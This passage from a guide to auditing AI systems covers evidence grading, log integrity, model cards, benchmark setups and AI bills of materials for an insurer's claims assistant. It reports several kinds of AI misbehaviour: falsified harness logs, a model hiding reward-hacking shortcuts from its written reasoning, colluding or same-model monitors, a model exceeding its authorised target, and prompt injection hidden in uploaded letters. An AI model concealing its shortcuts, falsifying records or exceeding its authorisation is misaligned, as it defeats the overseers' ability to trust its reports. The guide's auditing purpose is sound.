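Legal requirements to keep logs give auditors only limited help. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 for one large group of uses. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident.

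### How much access to ask for

The table also shows how much access the auditor needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines black-box access as being able to send queries to a model and read its answers, but not look inside it. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture and the training data. Grey-box access is in between and might include the model's written reasoning or the scores it uses to choose each token.

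The paper's list of access types extends well beyond the model to test logs, board minutes, approval emails, interviews, user complaints and even casual conversations with employees. The list was written with developers of the most advanced models in mind, and an insurer with one chatbot doesn't need all of it. More access can support a higher level of assurance, meaning the auditor's confidence in the conclusion, but every item takes time and raises questions of confidentiality.

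The auditor can check the test claim almost entirely with queries, by sending attacks to the assistant and reading the answers. Beyond that, the auditor needs only the version numbers, instructions and settings to know what was tested. A copy of the assistant with the classifier switched off also helps, because it shows how many attacks the vendor's model refuses on its own. The paper lists a similar kind of access, to model versions with minimal safeguards.

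Even a copy of the classifier's weights is not quite white-box access, because the insurer downloaded the classifier already trained and may know little about the training data. The publisher may not answer the auditor's questions, because it probably has no contract with the insurer.

An auditor can't test some claims by querying the system. Suppose the insurer also says that the vendor doesn't train its models on customers' conversations. No number of satisfactory answers would establish this, so the auditor needs the vendor's training records, or a report from another auditor who has examined them.

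Staff can explain where the documents are misleading. Kim and colleagues wrote interview questions for everyone involved with an AI system, including its leaders, developers, users and the people it affects. The answers describe how people built and ran the system, and the team combines them with data and test results that show what the system does. They tried the method on a document tagging tool at a private firm and a housing allocation tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. This evidence is early, and some of it comes from the method's own designers. At the insurer, the people who answer customer complaints may know about leaks that no log records. Their answers are still only inquiry, so the auditor should use them to decide where to look.

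### Who could have altered the record

An auditor who can see all of a vendor's files still has weak evidence if the vendor could have edited them last week. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade each record from 0 to 3 by who could have falsified it unnoticed. The table applies their scale to the insurer.

| Grade | Type of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
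| 0 | The system's own account | The system itself, its operator or the vendor | The assistant's summary of a conversation |
| 1 | A log that the system can't edit, but its operator or vendor can | The insurer's administrators, or the vendor | The request log on the insurer's server |
| 2 | A signed log that an outside party can show is unchanged | A provider that writes a false entry in the first place | A log whose hashes an outside firm stores every day |
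| 3 | A record from protected hardware that certifies which program produced it | Someone who has broken the hardware's protection | A log from a classifier that runs on such hardware |

The evidence as a whole gets the grade of the weakest record the opinion depends on. If the history claim depends on the request log, the evidence for it is grade 1, however well the insurer protects everything else. That may be acceptable for an insurer with no particular reason to deceive its own board. It would be less acceptable if the head of claims systems could edit the log and would lose a bonus over a leak.

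Even grade 3 can't show that a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish integrity, which is whether anyone altered the record, from coverage, which is what the record is about. In their example, a company recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses and computed a hash of each response. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its reading might have been partial. For 74 of them, the recording tool had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its maximum. The hashes of these truncated files were correct, but even if the company had signed them and had an outsider witness them, they would have been strong evidence only about the first eight megabytes of each response.

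The insurer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the tool that exports the request log stops at 500,000 rows. The export for March then covers about half the month, yet its hash still matches. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose attaching three statements to every important record: whether the recording finished, which population the record came from, and what it leaves out and why. Without these statements, the auditor can draw conclusions only about the part the record covers.

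### How much a conventional audit would find

Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the audit itself. One grade reflects who controls and pays the auditor. Another reflects how much technology the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system, because two systems built on the same model tend to overlook the same things. These grades also run from 0 to 3, and the audit as a whole gets the lowest of the three. Even an audit by a regulator-appointed auditor would get a 0 if the auditor used the audited company's own model to examine the system's account of itself.

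They then calculate what such grades might mean in practice. In their example of a conventional internal audit, a team uses a second agent to check the work of a first. Both agents run on the same family of models, and the second reads ordinary logs that an operator can edit. This audit would surface 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10 percent of faults, so out of 1,000 faults the first agent misses 100. They also assume that 90 percent of these misses have a cause that both agents share, so the second agent misses those 90 too. It catches almost all of the other 10, or about 9.9. They then assume that an internal team reports only 60 percent of what it finds, perhaps because its managers don't want to hear about faults, so about 5.9 of the 100 faults are reported.

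Ghanem and Al-Bander state plainly that the 5.9 percent follows from the chosen parameters and was not measured in a real audit. When they let the shared causes account for 80 to 95 percent of misses and the reporting rate vary from 40 to 80 percent, the result ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. The calculation also leaves out faults the human auditors find themselves, though a competent team would surely find some.

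The model includes two other types of fault: an operator who rewrites the log afterwards and two agents that secretly coordinate. The conventional audit finds neither, because the model also assumes that an editable log contains no trace of them. For the rewritten log, this assumption is hard to dispute if the auditor has nothing to compare the log with.

The comparisons between audits are more useful than the percentages. In the model, an outside firm that uses the same family of AI models as the assistant and has tamper-evident records finds 8.9 percent of the type of fault it is worst at finding. An internal team with different technology and grade 3 records finds 51.6 percent. These figures depend on the same kind of assumptions, so the insurer shouldn't quote them. But they are a reason not to grade the assistant's answers with the model that wrote them, even if an outside firm does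 the grading.

### Logs and reasoning as self-reports

The program that runs an agent, called a harness, usually also writes the log of what the agent did. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 harnesses and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then made one harness falsify its log, leaving out a model reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The harness protected its log with a hash chain, which still verified in all 28 runs because it could show only that nobody had changed the log after the harness wrote it.

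Logs can also have gaps that nobody intended. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and one similar rule, the logs of 19 out of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Of 365 unaltered logs overall, only 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of them came from this harness.

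Careful readers often miss tampering in logs. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each, mixed them with clean ones, and gave them to AI models and to people. The model that best told the two apart flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the clean ones. The human readers, by majority vote, caught 37 percent of the altered logs. The alterations were deliberately hard to spot, so cruder tampering might be easier to detect.

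A second record, which the researchers kept outside the harness, worked far better. In a test on 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. The insurer already has two similar sources, and the auditor should ask for records from both. The vendor receives every request the insurer sends to its model and can count them independently. The customer database can log which files the assistant opened, although the insurer's administrators may be able to edit that log too.

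Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out some of what they did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from a Google training run. The training penalised the model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty accidentally applied to its written reasoning too. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

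*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common during training, so the behaviour got worse while the reasoning looked better. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The percentages come from one small training run that did not produce a model for customers, and they may not carry over to other models.

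An auditor who had searched this model's reasoning for suspicious words would have reported an improvement. An admission of a shortcut in the reasoning is still a useful lead, but its absence is weak evidence that the model took none. The auditor can ask the vendor whether the model's training ever rewarded or penalised the written reasoning. If the vendor doesn't answer, the reasoning belongs at grade 0, with the rest of the assistant's account of itself.

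### When the evidence is missing

Sometimes the record an auditor needs doesn't exist. Zhao allows for this with three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if reliable records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

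The requirement for support is strict because the same log can fit both a true claim and a false one. If the assistant leaked a claim file once during the quarter and the log omitted that conversation, the log would be identical to one from the same quarter without the leak. An auditor who has only the log therefore can't conclude that there was no leak. Signatures on the log don't help, because the missing conversation was never in it.

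Suppose the insurer lost a week of logs in February when a disk filled up. If a customer complained in January and the auditor confirms from the remaining logs that the assistant showed this customer a neighbour's insurance claim, the history claim is contradicted despite the missing week. If the auditor finds no leak, the history claim is undecidable, because one could have happened during the lost week. The insurer can propose a narrower claim that leaves out that week, as long as the report discloses the omission.

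An auditor can report a missing permission as a violation only if the log that should contain it is complete for the relevant time. In Zhao's example, the agent sends an email for which the auditor can find no permission, but the server's log for that hour is lost, so the permission may have existed.

Zhao constructed these cases for teaching and has not tested the method on real audits. The method also leaves out sampling and how large an error has to be before it matters, which a professional opinion must address. A verdict of "undecidable" could also suit a company that keeps poor records, since no one can contradict its claims without evidence. Zhao would therefore report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. The insurer's board would then learn that nobody can say whether the assistant leaked data that week, and that a full disk was enough to lose the log.

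## Testing model cards and system cards

The insurer's auditor can interview staff and copy the classifier, but knows the vendor's model mainly from what the vendor publishes. Much of this is usually in a model card, which *MetaGAI* (2026) describes as a summary of a model's intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. Many cards also give the licence and some information about training. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in a 2019 paper. One of their sample cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs, and it gave error rates separately by age and gender.

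A system card does the same for a model with its safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product, not from the model alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, works through a long system card from OpenAI, with sections on biological and cyber threats, the company's internal use of the model, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Such a card describes the developer's own system, so if it mentions a filter in the vendor's chat app, the auditor has to ask whether that filter also covers customers who use the API.

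### What EU law requires developers to document

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a vendor that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) in the EU to keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. The vendor must give this file to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. Customers who build on the model get separate documents, which must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. The legal minimum for these documents includes acceptable uses, input formats, and the type and origin of the training data, but not test results. The vendor must also publish a summary of the training data.

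The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI provides a form for meeting the documentation duties. The form marks which entries are for the AI Office, which for national authorities and which for customers. Signatories with the most capable models also send the AI Office a report on each model's safety and security.

The insurer can therefore demand the customer documents, but it needs a contract clause to get the records behind the vendor's test results. The classifier's publisher may not have to give the insurer anything, because a filter with a single task is probably not a general-purpose model. Even if it is, the act exempts most openly licensed models from both sets of documents.

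### Matching the card to the deployed version

The auditor first checks the model version, because every number in the card depends on it. The assistant's code specifies the model name sent with each request, and the vendor's records should show which version answered. Both have to match the card. Some vendors offer a name that always points to their newest model, so a card that matched in January may describe a different model from the one in use in March.

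Even when the names match, a model card may not describe the model in use. Vendors sometimes serve a model in compressed form, with its weights rounded to fewer digits, which can change its answers. The auditor should ask whether the vendor tested the compressed model or the full one.

The developer may also have tested a version that customers can't get. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build. It also reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on a hacking test from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for that model.

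### Checking the card for completeness

It is better to list the required items before reading the card, because an auditor who reads it first will tend to judge it by what it contains. A good starting point is the list of 100 items in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which gives a definition and an example of a satisfactory disclosure for each item. The index used this list to score 13 developers of foundation models, which are large models that others build products on.

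The list should also define what counts as an answer. Earlier editions of the index gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but the researchers came to see phrases like "text generation" as useless. The 2025 edition requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically trained for. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) warns that counting filled fields in bills of materials can also overstate the quality of documentation.

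Model cards tend to cover technical matters most fully. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Over 90 percent covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics. Only about 60 percent listed unsuitable uses, and about 20 percent covered interpretability, or how far people can explain the model's output.

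Large developers also leave a lot out. Two members of Wan's team scored each company on each item, agreeing 89.4 percent of the time, and the companies could then correct the scores or disclose more. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The results on testing matter most to an auditor:

| Subject of the tests | Companies that report results | Companies that give the code and prompts |
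|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 |
| Risks | 4 of 13 | 1 |
| Effect of measures against those risks | 3 of 13 | 0 |

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but 55 of the 100 items were new and only 9 stayed the same, so the drop doesn't show that developers became much more secretive. The index measures disclosure, not accuracy, so a company could score well with false figures. The flagship models date from May 2025, and every company still competing at the frontier has since replaced its model.

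Before recording an item as missing, the auditor should search the developer's other documents. Wan and colleagues searched six companies' published material by hand and with an AI agent. For an average of 13 items per company, the agent found relevant information that the people had missed, and for an average of 8 it missed information that they had found. It was best at finding details scattered across many web pages, but it also returned irrelevant material, so an expert had to check its findings.

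### How the test setup changes a score

A card may give a score without describing the test, which can hide how much the score depends on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, and is unrelated to the PCAOB's benchmarking. It gives a model simple games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the result from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

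ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses an earlier model to explain the two setups. In the standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The twelve scores ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 percent. Even with effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7 percent in the adapted harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one.

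OpenAI's launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, announces an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9 percent in a sentence that doesn't mention a harness. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent in that harness, which is still a huge improvement. Sol also does better with help from the setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI ran Sol with its reasoning preserved and its older context summarised, and said that it then beat Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2 percent.

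OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup, without provider-specific settings, keeps the comparison fair. Both have a point, and neither of Astra's scores is wrong. A customer needs scores from one common setup to choose between vendors, but after choosing, it needs the score from the setup closest to its own product. The adapted harness uses API features that any developer can call, so the auditor can check whether the assistant's code uses them. If the code discards the model's reasoning after every request, the higher score comes from a setup that the insurer doesn't have.

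### What makes a reported number checkable

ARC Prize records the model name, reasoning level and token limits for each test and labels every ARC-AGI-3 result with its harness. An auditor needs this and somewhat more to check a number in a card:

| Item | What the developer has to give | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model name and date, and any compression of the weights | The score belongs to a model that customers can't get |
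| Prompt | The full text, with any worked examples | Different wording gives a different score |
| Tools | Everything the model could use, such as web search, and what the harness kept between requests | The score depends on help that the customer's product lacks |
| Effort setting | The reasoning level and the token limit | Customers use a cheaper setting and get worse results |
| Attempts | The number of tries at each task, and whether the score is the average or the best | Repeated tries make an unreliable model look reliable |
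| Grader | The person, program or model that graded the answers, and the rules it applied | The grader rewards answers that only look right |
| Uncertainty | The number of tasks and the margin of error | Readers take a chance difference for a real one |

The number of attempts can change a score as much as the harness does. A model that succeeds half the time on every task scores 50 percent on average with one try per task. If the developer allows five tries and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is about 97 percent (1 − 0.5⁵).

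The grader matters more now that developers often use one AI model to grade another. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. The auditor should ask for a sample of graded answers and have a person regrade them without seeing the original grades.

An auditor also needs to know the sample size behind a perfect result. OpenAI reports in its launch text that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0 percent of cases in a new test, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the 95 percent confidence level, Astra's true rate could be as high as 14 percent if the test had 20 independent cases, or about 1 percent if it had 300. OpenAI also says that Sol ran "without production safeguards", so an auditor would want to confirm that Astra did too.

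### Tracing and repeating a score

The auditor asks the developer for the stored test run behind each number that the audit opinion depends on, including the settings, the prompts, and every answer and grade. The auditor then checks that the version tested is the one the card describes and recalculates the score from the individual grades.

Counting the tasks is also worthwhile. Suppose a card reports 90 percent on a benchmark of 500 tasks, and the stored run contains 432 correct answers out of 480. The arithmetic is right, but 20 tasks are missing. If the developer dropped them because the model ran out of time, they should count as failures, and the score should be 86.4 percent.

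Many developers will refuse to give such records to an ordinary customer, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test. If the developer refuses, the auditor can ask for a report from an independent auditor who has seen the records, or repeat the test. If neither is possible, the auditor should treat the number as the developer's assertion and not rely on it.

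The auditor can repeat only part of a test, but should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Suppose the card reports 90 percent on 1,000 public questions, and the auditor runs a random 200 of them with the same setup. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is about 2 percentage points (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200)). A result of 87 percent is compatible with the card. A result of 84 percent is almost three standard errors below the reported score, and a result that low would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. The auditor should then look for a difference in setup before concluding that the developer's figure is wrong, since the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much the setup can change a result.

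An auditor who repeats a developer's test and gets the same result still doesn't know whether the model can do the task or has seen the answers. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the questions of a public benchmark. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests. An auditor can check for memorisation by writing new questions of similar difficulty. If the model gets 90 percent of the public questions right but only 70 percent of the new ones, it has probably memorised some answers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between what providers claimed and how their models performed in independent deployments.

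### Looking for what the developer left out

A card won't show whether the developer ran ten tests and published only the best four. The auditor can ask for a list of every test the developer ran on the version, including repeats, and compare it with the card. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. A developer could have chosen to publish any one of the twelve ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra. Readers can see the full range only because ARC Prize published it.

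Comparing versions of a card can reveal changes to published figures. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed. The model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back to 4.2. A rival model's score on a mathematics test fell from 87.8 to 78 percent and then settled at 83. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points, and Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Chen suggests that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. An auditor can require this in the contract and keep a dated copy of the card.

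A vendor may also drop a figure between versions. Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. If the vendor drops a test for privacy leaks from its card, the insurer's auditor should ask for the result.

Outside tests help show how selective a card is. The research firm Artificial Analysis measured a 51 percent hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra on its own knowledge benchmark, while OpenAI reported 4.2 percent on an internal test. The two tests probably measure different things, so both figures may be correct. But Reuel and Hardy found that OpenAI's system card gave almost no details of the internal test, not even the number of questions, so a reader can't tell which figure is closer to ordinary use. The auditor should also compare the card with incident reports, customer complaints and any red-team results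 the developer has shared.

### How much weight a card can bear

A model card is weak evidence by the usual rules because the developer wrote it, wants to sell the model, and rarely shows readers the underlying records. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework".

There is also a case for valuing cards more highly, because a developer that publishes a number commits itself in front of customers, competitors and regulators, any of whom may check it. Forlini could catch the changes to OpenAI's figures only because the figures were public. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities because reports of risks could expose them to lawsuits. If so, developers expect people to hold them to what they publish, which also gives them a reason to leave out bad news.

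I think the sceptics are right about what a card proves, and its defenders are right that auditors are better off with one.

The card turns vague assurances into specific claims that someone can test. A developer gains little by admitting that its model does badly in Welsh, so the auditor can usually accept such an admission without much further work, but a score of 99 percent needs to be checked with a test run. The insurer could also ask the vendor to guarantee in the contract that the card is accurate for the version supplied. This wouldn't make the numbers right, but it would give the vendor a reason to check them.

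### What the vendor's card cannot cover

The auditor next compares the uses described in the card with what customers do. Suppose an insurer's customer assistant runs on a vendor's model, and the vendor's card excludes medical advice and reports tests only in English. The auditor reads 300 conversations picked at random from the assistant's log and finds that 45 are in Spanish and that in 6 a customer asks whether an injury needs a doctor. The card has no test results for Spanish, the language of 15 percent of the sample, so the insurer has to test the assistant in Spanish or stop offering it in that language. It also has to decide how the assistant should handle medical questions.

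The classifier's card may show a worse mismatch. Suppose the publisher describes the classifier as a filter for prompts that tell a model to ignore its instructions. Someone who types in a neighbour's policy number gives no such instruction, so the publisher's results could be accurate and still cover only some of the attacks the insurer needs to stop.

Other gaps would remain even if the vendor wrote a perfect card, because the vendor tested its model without the insurer's additions:

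- **Prompts.** The insurer's instructions tell the model to protect personal data, but they may also tell it to resolve every query without passing the customer to an employee. The vendor has never tested how the model balances the two.
- **Data.** The assistant reads claim files with names and diagnoses. A model that has no access to a neighbour's file can't leak it, so a good privacy score from a test without such files says little about the assistant.
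- **Fine-tuning.** If the insurer pays to have the model fine-tuned on old claims correspondence, the card's results no longer apply, and the model might also memorise personal details from the letters.

A benchmark from the right industry doesn't close these gaps. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 percent on alignment in the GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. That result would be a good reason for an insurer to consider the model, but the benchmark didn't include this insurer's instructions, files or classifier.

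The insurer therefore needs its own system card for version 12 of the assistant. The card should list the names and versions of the vendor's model and the classifier, the full instructions, the blocking threshold, the data the assistant can open, the intended uses and the results of tests on the assembled system. The auditor can test this card the same way as the vendor's, but here the insurer holds the test records and can be required to produce them.

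## Testing an AI bill of materials

The system card for version 12 of the claims assistant names the vendor's model and the classifier, but the assistant also depends on hundreds of ordinary software components, and perhaps on a service that its engineers have forgotten. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of everything that goes into a program. The current guidance on its contents is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in other countries. For each component, the list should give the name, version, producer, licence and hash, and show which other components it needs.

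An SBOM is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component. A company with a good SBOM can search it and quickly learn whether it has a problem. CISA also wants readers to be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them if the component isn't listed. An incomplete SBOM is therefore dangerous, because a company that has the flawed component may stop looking for it.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), also called an SBOM for AI, lists the models, datasets, software and services that make up an AI system. The general SBOM elements apply to AI software too, but they let the author leave out files that contain no code. These arguably include a file of weights and the insurer's instructions to the vendor's model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) therefore advises organisations to require both an SBOM and an AIBOM. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used SBOM file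 formats, now have fields for models and datasets.

### What the G7 agencies ask for

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the members' national cybersecurity agencies, published 50 minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. They fall into seven clusters and supplement the general SBOM elements.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Example for the claims assistant |
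|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: its author, date, version and signature, and the tool that produced it | The insurer's engineers generated the list from source code on 20 January |
| System | 9 | The whole system: its components, data flows and intended use | Requests pass through the classifier to the vendor's model |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, training, limits, licence and hash | The classifier's version and the hash of its weights |
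| Datasets | 10 | The origin, content, sensitivity and licence of the data | The old attack attempts that the publisher used to train the classifier |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system | The software that runs the classifier on the insurer's servers |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, the producer's security contact file and links to known vulnerabilities | An input filter and a login check |
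| Performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operating figures | Results of robustness tests, and uptime |

One of the metadata elements, the generation context, records whether the author made the list from source code or from the finished program. A list made from source code describes what the engineers meant to install, which may differ from what is on the server.

The minimum elements are voluntary. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a US think tank memo, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that a list of "minimum" elements that nobody has to provide can't serve as a baseline. They also consider some elements, such as security controls, too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that such voluntary guidance often ends up in contracts, procurement rules and insurance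 questionnaires. Ordinary SBOMs are already compulsory for some products, such as certain medical devices in the US, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require them for software products from December 2027.

An auditor therefore can't report a missing G7 element as a breach unless a contract, a law or the insurer's own policy requires it. Asking why it is missing is still useful. CISA wants authors to state whether they don't know the information or are withholding it. If the vendor is withholding the origin of its training data, the auditor can ask for it under a confidentiality agreement, but asking again won't help if the vendor doesn't know.

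### How a valid list can be nearly empty

In July 2026, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* reported how much information these lists contain when a tool generates them from public pages. The researchers started with records of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each model, they ran a free generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, which reads the model's public page, writes a CycloneDX file and scores its completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54.3.

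A score of 54 sounds like a list that is about half complete. The category averages give a different impression:

| Category | Points available | Average coverage | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model-card fields | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
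| Total | 100 | | 57.00 |

The tool deducts 5 percent when five or more important fields are missing. That would reduce 57.0 to about 54.2, which is very close to the reported mean. Nearly all the lists therefore probably received this penalty.

More than a third of the points come from the required fields, which include the name of the file format and the list's serial number. The generator can fill these in without any information about the model. Even a list with the lowest observed result in every category would score 46.6 after the penalty, which was the lowest score in the study. The highest was only 68.7.

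Individual fields can be just as misleading. Almost every list contained a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text. A licence appeared in 73 percent of the lists, datasets in 39 percent and technical limitations in 17 percent. None of the lists gave an intended use. This is probably due partly to the tool that generated them, since most of the model cards that *AI Transparency Atlas* examined on the same site did list unsuitable uses. The researchers who studied the lists also warn that how the tool extracts information affects which fields appear.

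The study therefore shows what a tool can get from public pages, and a developer with access to its own records should do better. *AIGen* (2026) describes a generator that reads a project's code and training records. Its designers rated 91 percent of 124 fields in eight projects as perfect or good. The test was small. Also, a company that downloads a finished model has no training records to give the tool.

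According to *ES-Trace* (2026), existing AIBOM generators commonly take their information from model cards. An auditor therefore cannot verify such an AIBOM by checking that it agrees with the model card.

### Comparing the list with the running system

The auditor should identify the assistant's components independently, then compare them with the insurer's list. Four sources are useful, but each is incomplete. The code shows which models and packages the engineers call, but not an address that they keep in a settings file. Network logs show every outside service that the servers contacted, but not the classifier, which runs on the insurer's own machines. Cloud accounts show which services are switched on, though a department may have an account that the IT staff don't know about. Purchase records can reveal that account, but they don't include free downloads.

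The auditor has to pick components from the insurer's list and look for them in the running system to find entries that are out of date. The auditor also has to pick components from the running system and look for them in the list, because checking only the listed entries won't reveal omissions.

| Component | Entry in the insurer's list | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model | Name and version; hash unknown; training data withheld | The code requests this version, and the invoices come from this vendor |
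| Classifier | Name, version, hash and a permissive licence; no base model | The classifier is running, but its origin is unclear |
| Customer database | Name and version | The same version is running |
| Software packages | 310 packages | A second tool finds 352 |
| Translation package | Name and version | Engineers removed it two versions ago |
| Letter-reading service | No entry | The server sends scanned letters to it every day |

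The last row is the most serious. When customers upload scanned letters, an outside service uses a model to turn them into text. The claims department opened the account and pays for it with a company card. The engineers' tool listed the packages in the code and missed the service, because the service's address was in a settings file. The auditor noticed the service in the network log and then found the payments.

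So the insurer has been sending letters, some containing diagnoses, to a supplier it never assessed. The guardrail also has a gap, because its classifier checks what customers type but not the text of the letters, which goes straight into the prompt. Someone could therefore hide an instruction to the vendor's model in an uploaded letter. If the March tests included no such letters, the 1 percent claim doesn't cover this route, and the auditor has to extend the tests or narrow the claim.

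The 42 extra packages may matter much less, because tools often disagree. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three popular generators on 2,050 projects written in JavaScript and 1,276 written in Rust. They compared the results with each project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need. On the JavaScript projects, Syft listed an average of 44 percent of the packages, Trivy 33 percent and cdxgen about 99 percent. On the Rust projects, Syft listed all of the packages, Trivy about 84 percent and cdxgen nearly all. Without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy returned an empty list.

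Most of the differences were systematic. For example, the tools make different assumptions about which packages belong on the list, and the lockfiles contain packages that only developers use. The auditor should therefore sort the 42 packages by use before reporting an error. If 30 of them only help programmers test their code, the insurer may have had a good reason to leave them out, but the 12 that run on the live server belong on the list.

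A second tool can still miss some software. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites measurements showing that many popular container images (ready-made packages of software for a server) contain manually installed programs that common generators overlook. For a high-risk system, someone should inspect the files on the server itself.

### Following a model back to its base

The classifier's entry doesn't name its base model, which is the model the publisher fine-tuned to make the classifier. The auditor needs to know the base model because the classifier may have inherited its weaknesses, and because its licence may restrict what others can do with models derived from it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that checking such conditions means following the derivation through every generation. If the publisher fine-tuned a model that someone else had already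 fine-tuned, the auditor has to look at the classifier, that model and the original.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the base-model field on Hugging Face is optional, that nobody verifies it, and that over 60 percent of the models there have no documented parent. The paper's tool looks for a model's parent by comparing weights. It samples weights from the same positions in two models and measures their similarity, along with several other properties of the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derived model still closely resembles its parent. In one check, a compressed copy of a model had a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

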